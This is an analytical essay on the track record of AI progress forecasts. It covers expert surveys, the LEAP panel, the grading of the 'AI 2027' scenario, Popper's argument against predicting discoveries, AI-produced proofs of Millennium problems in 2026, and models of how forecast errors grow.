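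The respondents were an unusual group, and AI Digest found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something like human extinction. People who expect fast progress will look accurate in a year when it happens, and the same group might have done badly if progress had been slower.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

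The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is better designed to track changes in opinion because it keeps the same members, so the institute can check whether individuals have changed their minds. In the AI Impacts surveys, a new median can also come from new respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks.

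In early results from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The wording of one question caused trouble because it asked members to predict other people's predictions, and the institute's first report got this wrong. After readers noticed, the institute corrected the report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

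Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

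Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again above average, and models reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected models to handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the figure had passed $100 billion by July.

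Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. Second, he paid too little attention to small early gains on benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

This is useful evidence, but Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. They all concern the same eighteen months, so one unexpected acceleration could explain most of the misses. Some cautious forecasts also held up. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

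The two groups' FrontierMath forecasts are a reason to be cautious about relying on expertise. AI Digest's fairly junior readers correctly predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, with more information, most members of a carefully chosen panel expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026. Choosing the right people to ask mattered more than an extra half-year of data, and nobody had a reliable way to choose them in advance.

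### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. It includes many numbers so that people can check it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, compares its predictions for 2025 with what happened.

They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario had companies reaching $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, taking about six months instead of two, or roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

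Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%. In July 2026 they revised this to 75%, and a month later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave a range of 70 to 90%. Part of the increase came from new data, but some may have come from a change of method, because the group also dropped older predictions from the calculation. These included the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, on which models had scored 74.5% against a forecast of 85%.

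The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One graph also contained a mistake. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 0.66 times the pace on the published curve, but 1.04 times the pace the group had meant to show. These problems matter little over one year, and the group deserves credit for publishing them, but the 65% is better read as "somewhat slower than predicted" than as a measurement.

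The scenario's non-numerical forecasts were mixed. It put the gap between American and Chinese models at about six months, close to one analysis's estimate of seven. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign of that. Its largest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, which the AI Digest forecasters had also done.

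A much smaller scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), suggests that forecasters expected progress too early. It covers eleven high-profile predictions, of which five have been resolved. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four set dates that were too early, including claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the predictions were chosen for being bold, and the scorecard counts a late arrival as a miss, whereas by Todd's standard a prediction for 2025 that comes true in 2026 is nearly right.

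### Long-range dates change with the wording

All these scores are for near-term forecasts. The survey answers people quote most often are about HLMI, and these can't be scored yet. Researchers can check whether these answers stay the same when the facts haven't changed, and whether similar questions get similar answers.

In the 2016 survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first put the new median at 2059, later given as 2060, so the forecast had hardly moved in six years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* then reported a median of 2047 from the 2023 survey, which was conducted little more than a year after the previous one and soon after ChatGPT came out. A different sample may account for some of this thirteen-year drop, because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues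 in 2023 instead of two.

AI Impacts also asks when labour will be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast in 2023 was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The median for full automation also moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2138 to 2164, and then 48 years earlier in 2023.

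One possible explanation is that the question about full automation comes at the end of a list of specific occupations, which may lead people to picture the jobs hardest to automate. Whatever the cause, a well-formed opinion about when human-level machines will arrive shouldn't change by seven decades because a question says "occupation" instead of "task".

Forecasts also change substantially depending on whether a question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of its respondents to name the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half to give the probability by a given year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers about HLMI from the 2023 survey. The median respondent in the first group gave it a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent in the second group gave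 it only a 30% chance within 20 years, and a 50% chance within 40.

To get one date from these answers, analysts first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, each a year with a probability. The curve gives an implied probability for every year. They then average all respondents' probabilities for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. They can't average the years themselves because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

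Adamczewski tested how much each step matters. Earlier analysts had used gamma distributions, which are curves with two adjustable numbers that often can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that pass exactly through every point still gave almost the same pooled dates.

Other choices mattered much more. Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

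| Summary of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation alone, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle row differs slightly from the published 2116 because Adamczewski recalculated it. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, so 2047 and 2073 are both defensible summaries of the same answers. Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year and prefers to give the years when the chance reaches 20% and 80%. Even those years don't show how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048, on the combined definition, anywhere from 1% to 60%.

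AI Impacts' survey methods are reasonable. Its *FAQ* describes inviting about 20,000 researchers, paying them to encourage replies and testing the questions carefully. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, which is ordinary for a survey of this size, and the organisers vary the wording of questions to see its effects. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and treats them as rough estimates. The difficulty is that researchers who build AI systems may not have a settled view about when machines will be able to do everything.

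The newest survey in the series, from late 2024, covers 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates moved earlier again.

Surveys of other groups give very different results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff's higher expectations could be due to better information or self-selection, as with the AGI researchers who gave early dates.

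People who forecast as a hobby haven't been much steadier. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting, the estimated date for a fairly modest form of general AI started at 2055. It fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, then, according to Alexander, rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It dropped sharply again in April 2022, when Google published a larger language model that mostly confirmed existing trends. It hardly changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4, though both surprised other people.

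Forecasts based on explicit models also change. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and arrived at a median date of 2052. Two years later, Cotra changed it to 2040. In November 2026 several well-known forecasters changed their dates again after a single report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their revisions. A date that moves ten years every time a new model or report comes out was never precise to within ten years, even if it is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence.

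### Does accuracy at one year say anything about ten?

It would be convenient if it did. Funders could find the people who had forecast 2025 correctly and ask them about 2036.

In the most direct test so far, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of various dangers up to 2100, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as inaccurate ones, so their track records don't help us decide which side to believe.

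Accurate short-range forecasters may still turn out to be better on average at long-range forecasting, even though they disagree among themselves. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the institute could only compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100.

The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder forecasts for some benchmarks, but they were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Epoch AI gives a good reason why people's benchmark forecasts can differ from their expectations about HLMI. Two people may agree that models will score 90% on a test next year, while one thinks such scores mean HLMI is close and the other thinks they are weak evidence of how well models do real work. A year of scores can't show who is right about HLMI, because both made the same forecast.

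Metaculus has a longer record, but according to Alexander, most of its questions concern events a month or a year away. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that estimates an event's chances from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The advantage on AI questions was therefore about 70% of the overall advantage, not about half, as Alexander says. AI seems somewhat harder to forecast than other subjects, unless the site happened to choose harder questions about it. These figures combine short-range and long-range questions, so they don't show how quickly the advantage shrinks as the range grows.

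Levermore cites evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, so people who forecast well over short ranges may also do somewhat better over longer ones. But although AI researchers' 2016 forecasts were about right on the pace of progress over five and a half years, anyone who trusted the field's forecasts again in 2022 would have been badly misled within months.

Better evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions is resolved and the organisers can compare the accuracy of two- and three-year forecasts with that of eight-year forecasts. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

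## Can a discovery be forecast before it is made?

The philosopher Karl Popper believed logic alone could show that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. He made the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course, as many Marxists thought they could. According to the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface, he claimed to refute it "for strictly logical reasons".

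The core of the refutation has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would deny that knowledge affects history, but the claim that nobody can predict its growth is controversial. An essay on Mises Wire, a libertarian website, also treats this claim as the key to the argument. Popper's reason was that nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow, because then they would have learned it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave an example set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster explains by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents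 the wheel.

### What the argument rules out

Popper's reasoning is sound for the content of a discovery. Nobody in 1890 could have forecast the theory of relativity in full, because stating it would have meant discovering it. But the growth of knowledge also includes the timing and number of discoveries, which a forecaster can estimate without knowing their content.

When people know a question but not its answer, they can still predict when it will be answered. In 1990, someone with no idea of the proof could have guessed that a mathematician would prove Fermat's Last Theorem within ten years. Andrew Wiles did so in 1994. Rates are often easier to predict than dates. A patent office can predict next year's applications fairly well from recent totals, though its staff don't know what people will invent. The growth of knowledge also has observable causes, such as the number of researchers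 and the quality of their instruments.

Popper also words his conclusion too broadly. If knowledge influences history strongly but not completely, only the parts of history that depend on new knowledge become unpredictable. Popper accepted this and allowed that social scientists could still make conditional forecasts. The Mises Wire essay mentions a similar defence of Marx, that he described tendencies rather than inevitable events. A forecaster can also give an event a 20% chance without claiming to know what scientists will discover.

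Popper's argument helps to explain one kind of forecasting failure, though it doesn't establish the strong sceptical claim about AI research. If an AI capability depends on a method that nobody has invented, a forecaster can't use the method to estimate when the capability will arrive, and many people instead imagine a better version of the current method.

### Who expected the changes of method in AI?

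AI researchers have made major changes to their methods at least three times since 2012. In that year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that lets a model relate each word in a passage directly to the others. Most of today's language models use some version of it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

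Some people did foresee parts of this. Hinton and a few colleagues had worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field preferred other methods, though their long-held conviction wasn't a forecast of the 2012 breakthrough. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a better translation system and mentioned plans to try it on images, audio and video. The nearest thing to a public forecast of reasoning models came from Noam Brown, who had helped build the poker program Pluribus and joined OpenAI in 2023. He wrote that year that letting language models think for much longer could be worth the expense, for example for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He already knew that extra thinking time helped in poker. All these people were building the thing they expected, which fits Popper's argument, since they could foresee a little of it only because they had already discovered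 some of it.

Outsiders mostly extrapolated from what AI could do at the time. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects examples. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning was already making this untrue. Later in the decade, many people described AI as a machine for making predictions, and then researchers built systems that generate text and pictures. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

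Erdil recommends extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do passably. For tasks it can't do at all, Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, and gives an example of how to forecast a discovery without knowing its content. The discovery is a training algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and by Erdil's estimate the search can't have taken more than about 10^45 computing operations. AI researchers have so far spent at most about 10^30, and Erdil expects that total to grow a thousandfold, or by three powers of ten, by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each power of ten still to go, the chance of finding it by 2030 is:

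3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance of human-level AI is higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. This kind of estimate is consistent with Popper's logic. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is very little evidence for that.

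### Mathematics states its targets in advance

Forecasts about new methods are hard to score because nobody can describe a method before it is invented. Mathematics is a much better test because mathematicians can state a problem precisely before anyone solves it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Anyone could read the other six and forecast when AI would solve one.

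In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as VentureBeat reported, AI researchers estimated that AI was 27 years away from solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium problem, and 22 years away from proving theorems fit for a top journal. By December 2024, according to Todd, the median date for solving a long-standing problem was about 2054, a few years later than the survey's estimate, although AI had become much better at mathematics in between.

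Forecasters on Metaculus expected it sooner. A question that Metaculus (2024) opened in October 2024 had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. On an older question, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), the crowd put the probability at 38% in November 2025.

The LEAP expert panel asked about the same problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below about 30%. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained his less typical answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

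Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the boldest forecast. In July 2025, he said that AI-based "world class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year, according to a transcript in The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025). He reasoned that mathematics has a small, exact language, and that a computer can practise it indefinitely without sensors or outside data. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

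GESDA was much more cautious. *Mathematics*, from the edition of its Radar unveiled in October 2025, predicted that most mathematicians would be using AI for routine tasks in 25 years. It expected that in ten years AI would be proving small, separate parts of long proofs. GESDA also warned that the pace of mathematics has always been extremely difficult to predict.

| Forecast | What had to happen | When |
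|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI can solve problems such as a Millennium problem | about 2050 (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves such a problem | about 2054 (median) |
| Metaculus, October 2024 | AI solves one independently, in a peer-reviewed journal | December 2035 (median) |
| Schmidt, July 2025 | AI "world class mathematicians" emerge | within a year |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps, and the Clay Institute accepts it | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
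| Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| GESDA, October 2025 | Most mathematicians use AI for routine tasks | about 2050 |

Some mathematicians had made good forecasts much earlier. In 2000, Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of the work. He thought it would be short, because computers would become good enough during the next century to transform pure mathematics completely. In 2023, Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* judges that prediction accurate.

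### What AI solved in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured an upper limit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that a general model had produced the counterexample without human input or special training for mathematics. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution". A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

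The Decoder's August article reported daily news of AI results. Under the heading "The hardest problems remain out of reach", however, it said the Millennium problems were as far beyond AI as they were beyond humans. This was a reasonable reading of the public record. AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open research problems, and OpenAI's new Astra model had failed on the Millennium problems. The only hint of what was coming was Brown's opinion that more computing power could change that.

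On September 8, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The AI proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did as much work as one agent running continuously for about 100 years. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

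The method came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced singularities in related equations by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows, but the outside force they needed wasn't smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had already used AI to solve this problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI says rumours of their work inspired its own attempt. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's private prompts, and the dispute over credit continued after the announcement.

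Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most experts write the problem without any outside force, because they assumed it made no difference. OpenAI's AI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but some mathematicians may feel that it did so through a loophole. Forecasters had the exact question, but they couldn't have known that the answer would depend on the force most experts left out. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody even believed that a singularity existed.

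By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found every step valid, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge also tried to produce an English version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change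 Everything*. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result.

### A bad forecast can still get a good score

AI had solved two Millennium problems by the end of November 2026, but the expert panel's question about 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland gave "yes" a 2% chance because a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to qualify by the end of 2027.

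The median expert's 10% will therefore earn a Brier score of 0.01 under the panel's rules, which is excellent. If the question had been whether AI would find a correct proof by the end of 2027, the same 10% would have scored 0.81. Todd calls the 7% forecast "woefully off". It was, as a judgement about mathematics, but Todd will still get a good score for it if it was an answer to the panel's question.

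Even the 2030 question isn't settled. The Clay Institute took more than seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof in 2033 or later. If AI only assisted, the panel also requires five specialists to agree that its contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". They might disagree about Navier–Stokes, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had come so close. The Metaculus question is stricter because it requires an AI "operating independently", and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. It also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and it isn't clear how anyone would referee 17 million lines of code.

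Many of the experts who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 mentioned the two-year rule, so their answers understate how soon they thought AI might find a proof. The rule can't explain the researchers' forecast of 2054, because AI Impacts has traditionally asked when a task will be feasible, regardless of any prize. The researchers expected it to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months.

Schmidt's forecast is the hardest to score, because "world class" has no definition. When the forecast's year ended in July 2026, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and Gowers had twice seen a public model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. But the mathematician Abhishek Saha compared the best models to a solid and tireless PhD student, which is high praise but short of world class. A strict judge could say that Schmidt was a couple of months early,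 which is still far closer than almost anyone else in the table.

### Why most people expected it later

Many forecasters saw a gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that nobody had solved. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recalls that AI's success at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad shocked mathematicians but didn't necessarily mean that AI would contribute to research. One mathematician on the LEAP panel noted that students spend an afternoon on an Olympiad problem, using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd had assumed such a gap too. The distinction was sensible and seemed to hold for about a year, but it was a mistake to expect that AI would need decades to cross the gap.

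Forecasters also underestimated the early gains on benchmarks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, the set of extremely hard problems, by 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then, and models reached 94% in September 2026. Someone who thinks AI is five years from solving hard problems with known answers will naturally expect it to take much longer to solve unsolved ones. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a similar mistake in forecasts commissioned in 2021 for MATH, an easier benchmark. AI improved on it much faster than the forecasters had predicted.

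History offered little help. Several experts on the panel argued from the base rate, meaning how often people had solved such problems in the past. There are at least two ways to calculate it. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years since the institute announced the list. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within 15 years is:

1 − e^(−15/25) ≈ 45%

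Mayland counted from the time when mathematicians first posed the problems, which was about a century ago on average. That makes one solution in 700 problem-years, and with six problems left the chance becomes:

1 − e^(−6 × 15/700) ≈ 12%

Both figures are for a solution by anyone, with or without AI. The lower one is probably too low, because the institute chose problems that nobody had been able to solve. The bigger weakness is that both calculations assume future solvers will be like past ones, when the question was whether AI would change that.

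Some experts who gave low forecasts thought that language models could never do this kind of work and that AI would need entirely new architectures. One specialist wrote that current AI could get new results only by applying known techniques. This may be true of the Navier–Stokes proof, which followed a human strategy, but the limitation did not prevent AI from producing the proof.

Forecasters also had to decide which insiders to believe. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. In June, the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the Millennium problems. Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but a different company solved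 Navier–Stokes within about two months of the date he had suggested. Mayland gave Hassabis's statement more weight than any other evidence and ended up at 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median.

The Decoder's error had a simpler cause. The results published by August were already out of date, even for forecasts only a few weeks ahead. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof for the Euler equations by August 22 but hadn't published it, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model that the public couldn't use.

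### How far the lesson carries over to other research

The 28-year error about Millennium problems is not a reason to move every other forecast of AI research forward by the same amount, because mathematics suits AI unusually well. In Lean, a computer can reject a faulty step within moments, so thousands of agents can try bad ideas without wasting anybody's time, and developers can use the results to train better models. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove, but that is far less work than checking the proof. Several LEAP panellists rightly cited this ease of checking as the reason for their high forecasts.

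Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A biologist with a promising drug has to wait for cells, animals and patients to respond, and 10,000 agents can't make them respond faster. AI research falls in between. A computer can run and score an experiment, but training a large model takes weeks and a lot of money, and a higher score may not mean the model is more useful. Most research questions also lack the fixed wording of a Millennium problem, so people can argue for years about whether anyone has answered them.

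Erdil's reasoning suggests that AI may still surprise people in other sciences. Evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had almost no time to refine scientific reasoning, so humans should be less efficient at it and AI should catch up sooner. That fits what happened in mathematics, but mathematics is only one field, and the argument covers scientific reasoning, not laboratory work.

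AI's progress was uneven even within mathematics. In the summer of 2026, the mathematician Trefor Bazett said that AI was much stronger in graph theory than in other areas. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that he thought its abilities could remain uneven for a long time. He had expected AI to resolve only "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. By the end of November, AI had produced major results about fluids and prime numbers, so its strengths in the summer were a poor guide to where it would succeed next.

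A proof can also be checked without being understood. Tao has warned of proof overload, with results arriving faster than mathematicians can read them, and Gowers worries that the literature could grow enormously without any human community really understanding it. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few could explain why. GESDA's forecast is about most mathematicians' daily working habits, and the proofs of 2026 don't show how quickly those will change.

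## Why does a small error about the pace of progress grow so large in ten years?

Forecasters can be badly wrong about AI even when no discovery surprises them. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months, but someone who has measured it for a few years concludes that it doubles every seven. After one year the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.22, which is easy to overlook. In the second year the forecaster makes the same mistake, starting from a figure that is already too low, so the factor grows to 1.22 × 1.22, or about 1.5. The factor is about 7 after ten years and more than 50 after twenty.

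An error about the pace of progress compounds like interest on savings, where half a percentage point hardly matters in one year but matters a great deal by retirement. Forecasters handle this with logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition. On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line, and an error about its slope grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks. The error looks enormous only when the forecaster converts the logarithm back into hours or dollars.

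### Random shocks and a mistaken average

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast such errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage pushes the cost up this year, next year's change starts from the higher level. The same model works for performance, except that performance rises where cost falls.

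The forecaster doesn't know the true drift, so they average the last m yearly changes and assume this average will continue for t years. The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons.

One reason is that every year brings a new shock. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock (its standard deviation), each year adds K² to the expected squared error, which reaches tK² after t years. The typical error is the square root of that, K√t, which grows more slowly than t because good and bad years partly cancel out.

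The other is that the past m years had shocks too, so their average differs from the true drift. Averaging over m years reduces the expected squared error in the drift to K²/m. But the forecaster applies the same mistaken drift t times, which multiplies the error by t and the squared error by t². Adding the two parts gives:

expected squared error ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

The shocks matter more at first, and the mistaken drift matters more once the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. With six yearly changes to learn from (m = 6), the typical error in the logarithm is:

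- 1 year ahead: K × √(1 + 1/6) ≈ 1.08K
- 10 years ahead: K × √(10 + 100/6) ≈ 5.16K
- 20 years ahead: K × √(20 + 400/6) ≈ 9.31K

The forecast error is about 4.8 times as large at ten years as at one, and 8.6 times as large at twenty. With a record of 50 yearly changes, these ratios fall to 3.4 and 5.2 because the forecaster can estimate the drift much more accurately. Even a longer record cannot remove the part of the error that comes from future shocks.

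The size of the error depends on K. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K for three technologies to show the factor by which a forecast based on six yearly changes would typically be wrong.

| Technology | K | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Transistors | 0.24 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 2.5 | 73 | about 2,300 |

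A planner could tolerate the forecast errors for solar panels, but a 20-year forecast for DNA sequencing would be nearly useless. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have larger shocks, though they knew of no reason to expect this in advance. DNA sequencing improved faster than any other technology in their collection, with costs falling by about 57% a year. An ability that doubles every seven months improves even faster, so if AI fits the pattern, forecast errors for AI should be at least as large.

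### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on cost records for 53 technologies, including hard disks, beer, milk and dozens of industrial chemicals. Starting from each possible year, they forecast the cost in every later year of the record, using only the five yearly changes up to that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the forecast range much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. The formula treats each year's shock as independent, but in most of these records an unusually good year tended to follow another good one, so the shocks cancelled out less. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by carrying 63% of each year's shock over into the next, and the corrected model matched the errors well at almost every range.

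However, they chose the 63% carry-over to match the errors. When they estimated it directly from the cost records, it averaged only about 25%. They acknowledge that the records are too short to show whether the model is right. The formula is therefore a better guide to how fast errors have grown in the past than to why they grew.

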